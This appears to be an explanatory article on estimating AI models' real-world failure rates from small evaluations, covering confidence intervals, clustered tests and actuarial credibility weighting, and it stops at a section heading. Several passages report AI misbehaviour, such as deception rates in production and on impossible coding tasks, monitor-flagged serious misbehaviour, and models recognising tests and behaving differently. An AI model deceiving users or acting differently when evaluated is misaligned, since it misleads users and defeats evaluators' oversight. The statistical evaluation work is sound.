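# Estimating deployment-wide AI failure rates from small, uneven evaluations

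## What a deployment-wide failure rate is and why test scores do not give it

The deployment-wide failure rate of an AI model is the share of its real uses in which it gives a wrong answer or takes an action it should not have taken. Developers want to know this rate before they release a model, and auditors want it when they check the developer's judgement. Nobody can observe it before release, and nobody reads every conversation afterwards, so evaluators estimate it from tests, which are called evaluations, or benchmarks when many models answer the same fixed set of questions. The tests are usually uneven, with several hundred on some kinds of task, a dozen on others and none on the rest. A popular model may handle millions of tasks a day, so an estimate that is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point can be off by thousands of failures daily.

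Insurers and reliability engineers faced versions of this problem before AI evaluators did. Insurers had to price policies for customers with short records, and reliability engineers had to vouch for software after limited testing. Many of the methods evaluators now apply to AI models come from these two fields.

### Failures, cells and the usage mix

A *failure* is an output or action that a fixed, stated grading rule counts as wrong or harmful. A stricter rule produces a higher failure rate from the same outputs. The rule matters more for AI than for ordinary software, where a failure is a departure from the specification. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) that language models have no specification, and that people tend to judge them informally, by factual errors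 or by disagreement with human experts. Kaur argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that a harm rate is a joint property of the model, the way the testers tried to draw out the harm, the scoring rule, the threat they had in mind and the way they sampled their tests.

*Exposure* is the number of chances to fail, counted in a stated unit such as turns (one reply to one message), conversations, tasks or, for a driverless car, miles. A *cell* is a combination of model and task type, or of model and setting, for which somebody wants a failure rate, such as a particular model writing code. The *usage mix* is the share of real use that falls in each cell. Reliability engineers call it the operational profile and have long known that the same software can look reliable to one group of users and unreliable to another because they use it differently.

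With these terms the target is short to write down. If cell *i* has usage share wᵢ and true failure rate pᵢ, and there are *m* cells, the deployment-wide failure rate is

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

The shares add up to 1, so R is an average of the cell rates, each weighted by its cell's share of real use. The formula is exact as long as the cells cover all use and do not overlap. However, an evaluator does not know the cell rates pᵢ and usually does not know the shares wᵢ either.

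### Turns, conversations and users

The same behaviour gives different failure rates depending on whether failures are counted per turn, per conversation or per user each month, and all of these rates can be accurate. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of turns, and assume for now that turns fail independently. A conversation of *k* turns then contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the failure rate per turn. For ten turns, this is 1.0%. A user who has twenty such conversations in a month has an 18% chance of encountering at least one failure.

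Failures are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the rates per conversation and per user. It gives rates that are too high when failures cluster in a few conversations or users, and it can give rates that are too low when conversations are long. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. A per-turn failure rate measured in short tests would then underestimate the rate in long conversations.

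A model's failure rate can differ widely depending on whether it is measured per claim or per response. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports both rates for the same traffic. The model o3 made errors in 12.7% of its claims, and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major error. The figures for the older GPT-4o were 12.9% and 20.6%, so o3 did slightly better per claim but worse per response. Neither rate can be calculated from the other alone. An o3 response contained about nine claims on average, and if errors were independent across claims, about 70% of responses would have contained at least one. The reported response rate is much lower partly because it counts only major errors, and probably also because errors cluster in the same responses. Measured improvement also depends on the unit. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors,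 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the new model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error.

Counting by user also changes the rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. Those figures count a kind of conversation rather than model failures, but the same arithmetic applies to failures.

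Failure rates and usage shares in the target formula must use the same unit. Long jobs may make up a twentieth of all tasks but a far larger share of all turns, so multiplying a per-turn failure rate by a per-task usage share gives a meaningless number. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count in tasks, where a task may include several prompts that serve a single goal. Prompts within a task depend on each other too heavily to be treated as separate trials.

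### A five-task example

The following data are invented and are counted in tasks. A model handles 10 million tasks a day, divided into five types. In "agentic tool tasks", the model acts through software, such as a browser or file system, instead of only replying.

| Task type | Failures / tests | Failure rate in tests | Share of tests | Share of real use | Failures a day at the tested rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
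| Writing | 4 / 1,000 | 0.4% | 48.3% | 40% | 16,000 |
| Information lookup | 9 / 600 | 1.5% | 29.0% | 30% | 45,000 |
| Coding | 8 / 400 | 2.0% | 19.3% | 15% | 30,000 |
| Health advice | 2 / 50 | 4.0% | 2.4% | 10% | 40,000 |
| Agentic tool tasks | 0 / 20 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 5% | 0 |
| All | 23 / 2,070 | 1.11% raw, 1.31% usage-weighted | 100% | 100% | 131,000 |

The raw score divides all failures by all tests: 23/2,070, or 1.11%. At 10 million tasks a day that predicts about 111,000 failures. The usage-weighted rate puts the tested rates into the target formula:

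0.40 × 0.4% + 0.30 × 1.5% + 0.15 × 2.0% + 0.10 × 4.0% + 0.05 × 0% = 1.31%

which predicts 131,000. The raw score is also a weighted average, but its weights are the shares of tests, and nobody chose those to match real use. Writing is cheap to test and the model is good at it, so writing pulls the raw score down. Health advice makes up a tenth of real use and only a fortieth of the tests.

The usage-weighted rate is the better of the two, but it is still naive. Nearly a third of its predicted failures, 40,000 a day, are extrapolated from two failed health tests. If the model had failed one fewer health test, the total would have dropped by 20,000 a day, as much as the difference between the two methods. The formula also assumes a zero failure rate for agentic tasks because the model failed none of 20 tests, so it predicts no failures in half a million daily tasks.

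### From a set of questions to a rate

An evaluator who reports 8 failures on 400 coding questions has measured the failure rate on those 400 questions. The deployment-wide rate depends on the failure rate across all the coding tasks that users will bring. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "benchmark accuracy" in its *New Report* for accuracy on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy across the wider population. The score on the fixed set can be nearly exact while the rate in the wider population stays uncertain. To estimate the wider rate from the score, evaluators usually assume that the questions are independent random draws from the population. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) states that assumption openly and notes that somebody may have picked the questions by hand.

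Under that assumption the natural description of a cell is the *binomial model*. It treats each test as a toss of the same lopsided coin, with probability p of failure, and gives the chance of exactly *k* failures in *n* tests as

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the *n* tests fail. For the agentic cell, with no failures in 20 tests, the expression shrinks to (1 − p)²⁰. If the true rate were 1%, a clean record would turn up 82% of the time. If it were 5%, a clean record would still turn up 36% of the time. Twenty passes do little to tell the two apart.

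The binomial model gives the probability of test results for a known failure rate. To infer an unknown rate from test results, evaluators can use Bayes' rule, provided they first state what they believed before testing. The *prior* is the probability distribution they assign to the rate before seeing the results, and the *posterior* is the distribution after. Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing, that the agentic failure rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. Multiplying each prior probability by the chance of seeing no failures in the tests gives 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 for the lower rate and 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 for the higher. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives posterior probabilities of about 70% and 30%. The expected rate falls from 3% before the tests to 2.2% after them, which is about 11,000 failures a day, whereas the naive total included none.

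Real analyses spread the prior over every rate between 0 and 1, most often with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of earlier results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. A Beta(2, 2) prior acts like two heads and two tails already observed. Three heads in ten tosses turn it into Beta(5, 9), with a mean of 5/14, or about 0.36. This is between the prior mean of 0.50 and the observed rate of 0.30, and more tosses would pull it closer to the observed rate. Their paper limits the binomial model to tasks that start in a fresh session, because in long agentic work one step's outcome affects the next.

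### What the estimate has to bridge

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world. The term covers several distinct gaps, which come from few tests, a different mix of tasks, imperfect grading, unrepresentative test conditions and a changed model. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) writes the difference between deployment and benchmark performance as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption that may fail. The sum is approximate because each contribution's size depends on the order in which one drops the assumptions, but it helps to rank them.

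More testing solves only the problem of having too few tests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had the model redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, an automated monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, a rate of 0.063%. Under the binomial model, the standard deviation of that count is about six flags, which is tolerable for such a rare event. But a large sample does not make the staff's tasks resemble what the public asks for, and OpenAI itself treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use.

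When a test's mix of tasks differs from that of real use, the overall failure rate is distorted even if the rate for every cell is right, as the five-task example showed. Benchmark suites often give each task family equal weight, which would produce 1.58% in that example. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calculates the distortion for a simplified case in which real use falls most often into the wide gaps between things a model knows well. In that case, the average error variance that users encounter is 1 + CV² times the benchmark's, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap widths divided by their mean. At a CV of 1, users encounter twice the benchmark's error variance. The mix can also differ within a cell. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes benchmarks that lean towards easy questions, where models perform alike, and others that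 have no questions in some range of difficulty, so a real improvement in that range doesn't change the score.

Every count in the table depends on a *grader*, the person or model that decides whether an output is a failure, and graders make mistakes. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. When failures are rare, a grader with a low false-alarm rate can still flag more acceptable outputs than real failures, much as a good medical test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

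Reweighting cells cannot correct for some differences between test conditions and real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, list three weaknesses of the usual safety tests: they cover too few uses, they draw on prompts chosen because they provoke failures, and models sometimes recognise them as tests and behave differently. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how widely GPT-5.2 Thinking's deception rate varied with conditions. The model was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic, on 5.4% of prompts like those that had drawn out deception before, and in 25.6% of coding tasks that OpenAI had designed to be impossible. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and required a strict answer format, the rate reached 88.8%. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 7.7% to 1.6% in production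 but rose from 17.6% to 25.6% on the coding test. Hard tests like these are useful for finding weaknesses, but OpenAI warns against reading their error rates as production rates.

Failure rates also depend on ordinary settings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained errors with web search on, and 12.0% with it off. Models can also notice that they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models.

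Finally, the model in use may not be the one that evaluators tested. Developers update models after launch, sometimes under the same name, and replace them within months. *When LLMs get significantly worse* covers the mildest case, an optimized version of an existing model that may have lost some accuracy. Both versions can answer the same questions, so comparing them can remove much of the chance variation from the choice of questions. A new generation is a larger change, and an auditor who had applied GPT-5.1's production deception rate to GPT-5.2 would have overstated the newer model's rate almost fivefold.

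## What a few tests say about one task

If an evaluator drew another 50 health questions and tested the same model again, it would probably not fail exactly two of them. Under the binomial model, the failure rate observed in *n* tests varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which statisticians call the *standard error* of a proportion. Nobody knows p, so evaluators usually put the observed rate in its place. For health advice this gives √(0.04 × 0.96/50), or 2.8 percentage points. For writing, with its thousand tests, it gives 0.2 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tests.

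The usual 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The "95%" describes the procedure. If evaluators repeated the testing many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The 1.96 comes from the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which the average of many independent results roughly follows, according to the central limit theorem.

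The normal approximation is poor when there are few tests or few failures. For health advice, it gives an interval from −1.4% to 9.4%, but a failure rate cannot be negative. For agentic tasks, the standard error is √(0 × 1/20) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 passes don't prove that the model never fails. The standard error is calculated from the observed rate, so when chance makes that rate too low, the interval is also too narrow.

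The bootstrap, a popular alternative, resamples the test results at random many times and measures how much the average varies. When all 20 results are passes, every resample is also 20 passes, so the interval has zero width. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes this problem for both the bootstrap and intervals based on Student's t distribution, which widen the normal interval slightly for small samples.

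### Three better intervals

The *Wilson interval* keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error at each candidate value of the true rate, instead of at the observed rate. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors from the observed rate p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

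For health advice the centre of this interval is 7.3%, well above the observed 4%.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses binomial probabilities instead of the approximation. Its upper limit for health advice is the failure rate at which two or fewer failures in 50 tests would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower limit is the rate at which two or more failures would have that probability. If the tests are independent, intervals calculated this way are guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are somewhat wider.

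The *Jeffreys interval* is a Bayesian interval that starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior, which acts like having already seen half a failure and half a pass. After *k* failures in *n* tests, the posterior is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). The interval is the middle 95% of that posterior, except that the lower limit is set to zero by convention when there are no failures.

| 95% interval | Health advice, 2/50 | Agentic tool tasks, 0/20 |
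|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Jeffreys | 0.8% to 12.2% | 0% to 11.7% |

At a million health tasks a day, the Wilson interval stretches from 11,000 failures to 135,000.

The normal interval is unreliable when few tests fail, even if there are many tests. Writing, for example, has four failures in 1,000 tests, which gives a normal interval of 0.01% to 0.79% and a Wilson interval of 0.16% to 1.02%.

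### No failures, and the rule of three

After a clean record, evaluators mostly want to know how high the true rate could still be. A one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 20 tests this gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. The Clopper–Pearson limit in the table is higher, at 16.8%, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% on each side.

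Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. Kaur credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983, and applies it to sets of harmful prompts. No failures in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. For 20 tests the rule gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure. An upper limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 tests with no failures. Estimating much lower failure rates requires other methods, which a later section covers.

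The Wilson method is less safe for setting an upper limit on harm. Its one-sided limit for 0/20 is 11.9%, but a model with a true failure rate of 12% would pass all 20 tests 7.8% of the time, more often than the nominal 5%. The exact calculation is the better choice here, even though it gives a higher limit of 13.9%. In the five-task example, 13.9% of half a million agentic tasks is about 70,000 failures a day, in a cell that added no failures to the naive total.

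### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Small tests are common because good questions are expensive to produce. FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which had fewer than three. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to check how well the usual error bars work on small tests. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and generated 200 artificial test sets for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then computed each method's intervals for all 80,000 sets and measured its *coverage*, which is how often the intervals contained the true rate.

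Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also covered it less often than it should. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had close to their stated coverage at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two. They find the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide for general use. They don't object to the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but see no reason to prefer it, since the alternatives are as easy to compute.

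The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all success rates, most of them far from the extremes, so it understates the shortfall for released models, which usually fail rarely. If the true failure rate is 1% and the evaluator runs 100 tests, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures, which gives a normal interval of zero width. The normal interval's coverage therefore drops to about 63%, compared with 92% for Wilson's and 98% for Clopper–Pearson's.

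Later simulations support this. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 tests, warned researchers against bootstrap intervals, and called the normal approximation unrealistic for small, custom test sets. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two most widely used methods, the normal interval and the basic bootstrap, have the worst coverage.

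Even with a good interval, we still have to choose a single best estimate. For 0 failures in 20 tests, the uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 1/22, or 4.5%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%. Both priors are supposed to be uninformative, but on half a million agentic tasks a day, the first implies about 23,000 daily failures and the second about 12,000. Twenty tests are too few to show which estimate is better, which is the main reason for borrowing information from other cells, as insurers do.

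### Tests that share a source

All of these intervals assume independent tests. Benchmarks often break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, or several versions of one template with different names and numbers. If a model misreads the passage, it may fail every question about it.

Suppose the tests come in groups of *m*, and any two results in the same group have correlation ρ. Each result then adds its own variance to the total plus a covariance with each of its m − 1 companions, so the variance of the average is larger than for independent tests by a factor of

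1 + (m − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would give the same precision. The effective sample size equals the number of tests when ρ = 0 and the number of groups when ρ = 1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name, collected 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt, with ρ = 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so the effective sample size was about 407.

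Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard correction from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. *Clustered standard errors* estimate the dependence from the results themselves. They add to the usual squared standard error the sum

(1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same group, where sᵢ is the score on a question and s̄ the average score. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, RACE-H, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

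Miller's correction, clustered standard errors, needs many groups of questions to work well. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gave intervals with poor coverage on small test sets. Only a Bayesian model in which each group had its own success rate was accurate at all sizes.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how reusing templates affects the precision of scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across repeated draws was 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the target score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%. Ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ, so Qiu estimated ρ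 from separate pilot questions and widened the intervals accordingly. That brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for the grouped designs.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the source. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found that the repository explained only about 3% of the variance for a typical system. Forty tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

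### Many runs of few prompts

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Running each prompt repeatedly reduces this randomness, but it does nothing about which prompts happen to be in the test. With N prompts and R runs of each, the variance of the score is

(B + W/R) / N

where B is the variance of the true failure rates between prompts, and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. More runs shrink only W/R.

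*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompt templates. On average, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. Miller had calculated that repetition could narrow it by up to 42% in a more favourable hypothetical case, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

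The table shows what this means for a budget, using the 2% failure rate of the coding cell in the five-task example and the borrowed correlation of 0.744.

| Design | Total runs | Worth in independent tests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, once each | 400 | 400 | 0.70 points |
| 80 questions, 5 times each | 400 | 101 | 1.40 points |
| 20 questions, 20 times each | 400 | 26 | 2.72 points |
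| 400 questions, 5 times each | 2,000 | 503 | 0.62 points |
| 2,000 questions, once each | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.31 points |

Running the same questions five times as often barely improves the estimate, but using those runs on new questions instead more than halves its error. Repetition would help more with a model that fails occasionally on every prompt, because its results on the same question would be less correlated. Zhou and colleagues also used a fairly low randomness setting, which favours consistent answers.

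Repetition is still useful for measuring a model precisely on a fixed set of prompts, and two or three runs are enough to estimate B and W. It can also be a better use of the budget than adding questions when questions are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate that this happens once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) extends this kind of planning to prompt wording. It assigns each source of error a variance that shrinks as the evaluator averages over more items, wordings or runs.

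When every test passes, dependence between tests can greatly raise the upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the 20 agentic tests were five scenarios run four times each. If runs of the same scenario always agreed, the evaluator would have only five independent tests, and the one-sided upper limit would rise from 13.9% to 45%. For intermediate correlations, Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Among other options, she recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate drawn from a Beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.744, that model gives a limit of about 34%. The evaluator has to get the correlation from elsewhere, because 20 passes contain no information about it.

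Reports often leave out what readers need for such a correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which lists harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card omits how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response was 0.24% if each flagged prompt produced one harmful response, and 1.2% if all five were harmful.

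Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, model the randomness of generation directly. They give each prompt its own failure probability with a Beta prior, then update that prior with the results of the prompt's runs. Sampling from the resulting posteriors gives a distribution for any summary of the whole prompt set, such as the average or highest failure probability.

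The worst prompt can matter more than the average. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the estimated probability was 90% that GPT-4o mini refused at least one request less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that request could succeed on almost every attempt. On 27 web-search questions from GAIA, accuracy was 63% in a single run, while the posterior from repeated runs centred on 54%. Part of that gap may arise because the single run always used the model's most likely next word and the repeated runs did not.

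These posteriors describe a fixed set of prompts. With enough runs they become very narrow, even for 27 questions, but the failure rate on new questions stays as uncertain as before. Evaluators also need to choose the prior carefully when failures are rare. If an evaluator ran the 400 coding questions once each with a uniform prior on every question, the expected failure probability would be 1/3 for each question passed and 2/3 for each question failed. The average would be 34%, although only 2% of the runs failed. Kher and colleagues suggest linking the prompts through a hierarchical model as future work.

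### The error of the usage-weighted total

Returning to independent tests, the standard errors of the five cells combine into one for the usage-weighted rate of 1.31%. If the usage shares are known exactly, it is

√(Σ wᵢ² × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/nᵢ)

| Task type | Share of use | Standard error of cell rate | Share × standard error | Part of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 40% | 0.20 points | 0.08 points | 5.5% |
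| Information lookup | 30% | 0.50 points | 0.15 points | 19.0% |
| Coding | 15% | 0.70 points | 0.11 points | 9.5% |
| Health advice | 10% | 2.77 points | 0.28 points | 66.0% |
| Agentic tool tasks | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The estimated total failure rate has a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. A 95% interval based on the normal approximation runs from 0.64% to 1.98%, or from 64,000 to 198,000 failures a day. Health advice accounts for two thirds of the variance but only a tenth of the use. Adding 50 health tests with the same failure rate would lower the standard error to 0.28 points, while adding a thousand writing tests would leave it at 0.34.

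The usual formula gives the agentic cell zero variance, although that cell has the fewest tests. If its true rate were at the upper limit of 13.9%, the model would fail about 200,000 times a day in total, which is outside the interval. Replacing the zero with the variance of the cell's Jeffreys posterior would make the cell the second-largest source of uncertainty and raise the standard error of the total to 0.38 points. An evaluator who added tests only where the usual formula gives the most variance would never add any for agentic tasks.

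## Insurance credibility: how much weight a thin record deserves

Insurers often have to set a price for a client whose own claims record is too short to price from. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* gives the example of a small employer buying dental cover for its male staff aged 18 to 25. Three years of records add up to only 30 person-years, with an average cost of $593. The insurer also has a *manual rate* of $700, calculated from a much larger set of customers. The employer's record describes the right people but is short. The manual rate is stable but mostly describes other people. Actuaries combine the two:

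estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × group rate

An evaluator with two failures in 50 health tests has the same problem as an insurer with a thin claims record, and can also estimate each cell's failure rate partly from its own tests and partly from the other cells. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. The difficulty is choosing the *credibility weight* Z, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the estimate relies on the cell's own tests.

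### Limited-fluctuation credibility

The oldest method starts from the actuary Mowbray's 1914 question of how large a payroll an employer needs before its own record gives a dependable rate. Actuaries call this size the *full-credibility standard*, and a client that meets it gets Z = 1.

Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, derive the standard from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. If an actuary expects *n* claims, the actual count has a standard deviation of √n. Suppose the actuary wants the count to fall within a fraction *k* of its expected value with probability P. Under the normal approximation, the permitted deviation kn must equal y standard deviations, where y depends on P and is 1.645 for P = 90%. So kn = y√n, which gives

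n₀ = (y/k)²

For P = 90% and k = 5%, this is (1.645/0.05)² = 1,082 claims, a figure in common use among actuaries.

The standard is a number of claims rather than customers, so an evaluator would need 1,082 failures to meet it. At the five-task example's raw failure rate of 1.11%, that would take about 97,000 tests, and the example has 2,070 across all five tasks.

For smaller records, actuaries use the *square-root rule*, Z = √(n/n₀). The estimate includes the client's average multiplied by Z, and the variance of that term is Z²σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one observation. This value of Z makes that variance equal σ²/n₀, the variance of an average over n₀ observations. In the dental example the standard, n₀, is 123 person-years, so a record of 30 person-years gets a weight of √(30/123) = 0.49, and the price is $647.

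Limited-fluctuation credibility keeps prices stable, but nobody has shown that its weights give the most accurate estimate. *Problems with the approach*, a section of the textbook *Loss Models*, criticizes the method for having no underlying model that implies a weighted average, offering no guidance on choosing k and P, and treating the group rate as if it were exactly right. The choice of k and P matters a great deal, since the standards in Mahler and Dean's table range from 18 claims to 151,367. At the overall failure rate, the expected number of failures in the writing cell's 1,000 tests is 11. The 1,082 standard gives that cell a weight of 10%, while a looser standard of 30 failures (P = 90%, k = 30%) gives it 61%.

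The rule also leaves out how much clients differ from each other. A study note from the Society of Actuaries (2018) points out that if all clients in a class have the same expected losses, an insurer has no reason to look at individual records and can charge everyone the class rate.

### The weight with the least squared error

Bühlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, derived a weight that does take those differences into account. In the terms used here, he treated each cell's true failure rate p as a random draw from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ², the *between-cell variance*. Individual test results in a cell vary around its p, and the average of this variance across cells is s², the *within-cell variance*. The evaluator observes a failure rate p̂ in *n* tests and wants the estimate of the form a + bp̂ with the smallest expected squared error.

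The error splits into two parts:

a + bp̂ − p = b(p̂ − p) + [a − (1 − b)p]

The first part is chance variation in the tests, which averages zero whatever the true rate is. The two parts are therefore uncorrelated, and the expected squared error is

b²s²/n + (1 − b)²τ² + [a − (1 − b)μ]²

Setting a = (1 − b)μ removes the last term. Differentiating the rest with respect to b and setting the result to zero gives bs²/n = (1 − b)τ², so

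b = n/(n + K), with K = s²/τ²

This b is the credibility weight Z, and the estimate is Zp̂ + (1 − Z)μ. The *credibility constant* K is the number of tests at which a cell's own record and the group mean get equal weight. K is larger when single tests are noisier and smaller when the cells differ more. A larger K gives the group mean more weight.

The derivation uses only means and variances, so it holds for any distribution of claims or failures. If the evaluator knows μ, s² and τ², the credibility estimate's squared error, averaged over many cells from the same group, is Z times that of the observed rate alone, or a quarter as large when Z = 0.25.

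The formula, applied to the dental example with three other invented groups for comparison, gives K = 2.6 and a weight of 0.92 for the employer's record, compared with 0.49 under the square-root rule. This lowers the price from $647 to $602. Because the groups differ a lot, 30 person-years of the employer's own data are a better guide to this employer than the manual rate is.

Mahler and Dean illustrate the two variances with dice. A bag holds 60 four-sided dice, 30 six-sided and 10 eight-sided, and somebody draws one at random and rolls it. The average variance of a roll for a given die is 2.15, and the variance between the dice's means is 0.45, so K = 2.15 / 0.45 = 4.8 and a single roll gets a weight of 0.173. Only an eight-sided die can roll an 8, so after an 8 the correct estimate is that die's mean, 4.5, but the credibility formula, being linear, gives 0.173 × 8 + 0.827 × 3 = 3.87. Bühlmann's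 estimate is the best linear approximation to the full Bayesian answer, and the two agree exactly in some cases, including failure counts with a beta prior, which the next section covers.

### Unequal exposure and the estimation of K

Bühlmann's first model assumes that each client has the same exposure in every period. In 1970 he and Straub extended it to clients whose exposure changes. An exercise in Dean's *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* describes a firm with 9, 12 and 15 vehicles in successive years and 5, 4 and 4 claims. The firm's average claim rate over these 36 vehicle-years has a variance of s²/36, so exposure replaces *n* and Z = 36/(36 + K). Across firms, the claim rate averages 0.5 per vehicle, and the variances in the exercise give K = 10. The firm's own rate of 0.36 therefore gets a weight of 0.78, and the estimate is 0.39 claims per vehicle, or about seven claims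 for next year's fleet of 18.

For an AI evaluator, the exposure is the number of tests in the cell. If tests share a source, the effective sample size should replace that number. With five agentic scenarios run four times each and the correlation of 0.744 used earlier, the 20 tests give about as much information as six independent tests.

In 1965 Bühlmann noted that nobody had yet worked out how to estimate the two variances from data. The Bühlmann–Straub estimators do this without assuming a shape for either distribution. For pass/fail tests in *m* cells, with nᵢ tests in cell *i* and N tests in total, the within-cell variance is

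s² = Σ nᵢp̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) / (N − m)

The between-cell variance takes more care, because observed rates would differ between cells even if the true rates were identical. The estimator measures the spread of the observed rates around the overall rate p̄ and subtracts the part that chance alone would produce:

τ² = [Σ nᵢ(p̂ᵢ − p̄)² − (m − 1)s²] / [N − Σ nᵢ²/N]

The denominator corrects for unequal numbers of tests. With K = s²/τ² and the resulting weights Zᵢ, the group mean is

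μ = Σ Zᵢp̂ᵢ / Σ Zᵢ

Dean shows that this choice of mean keeps the estimates "in balance," meaning that the estimates multiplied by the exposures in the data add up to the actual number of claims.

### The five-task example with credibility weights

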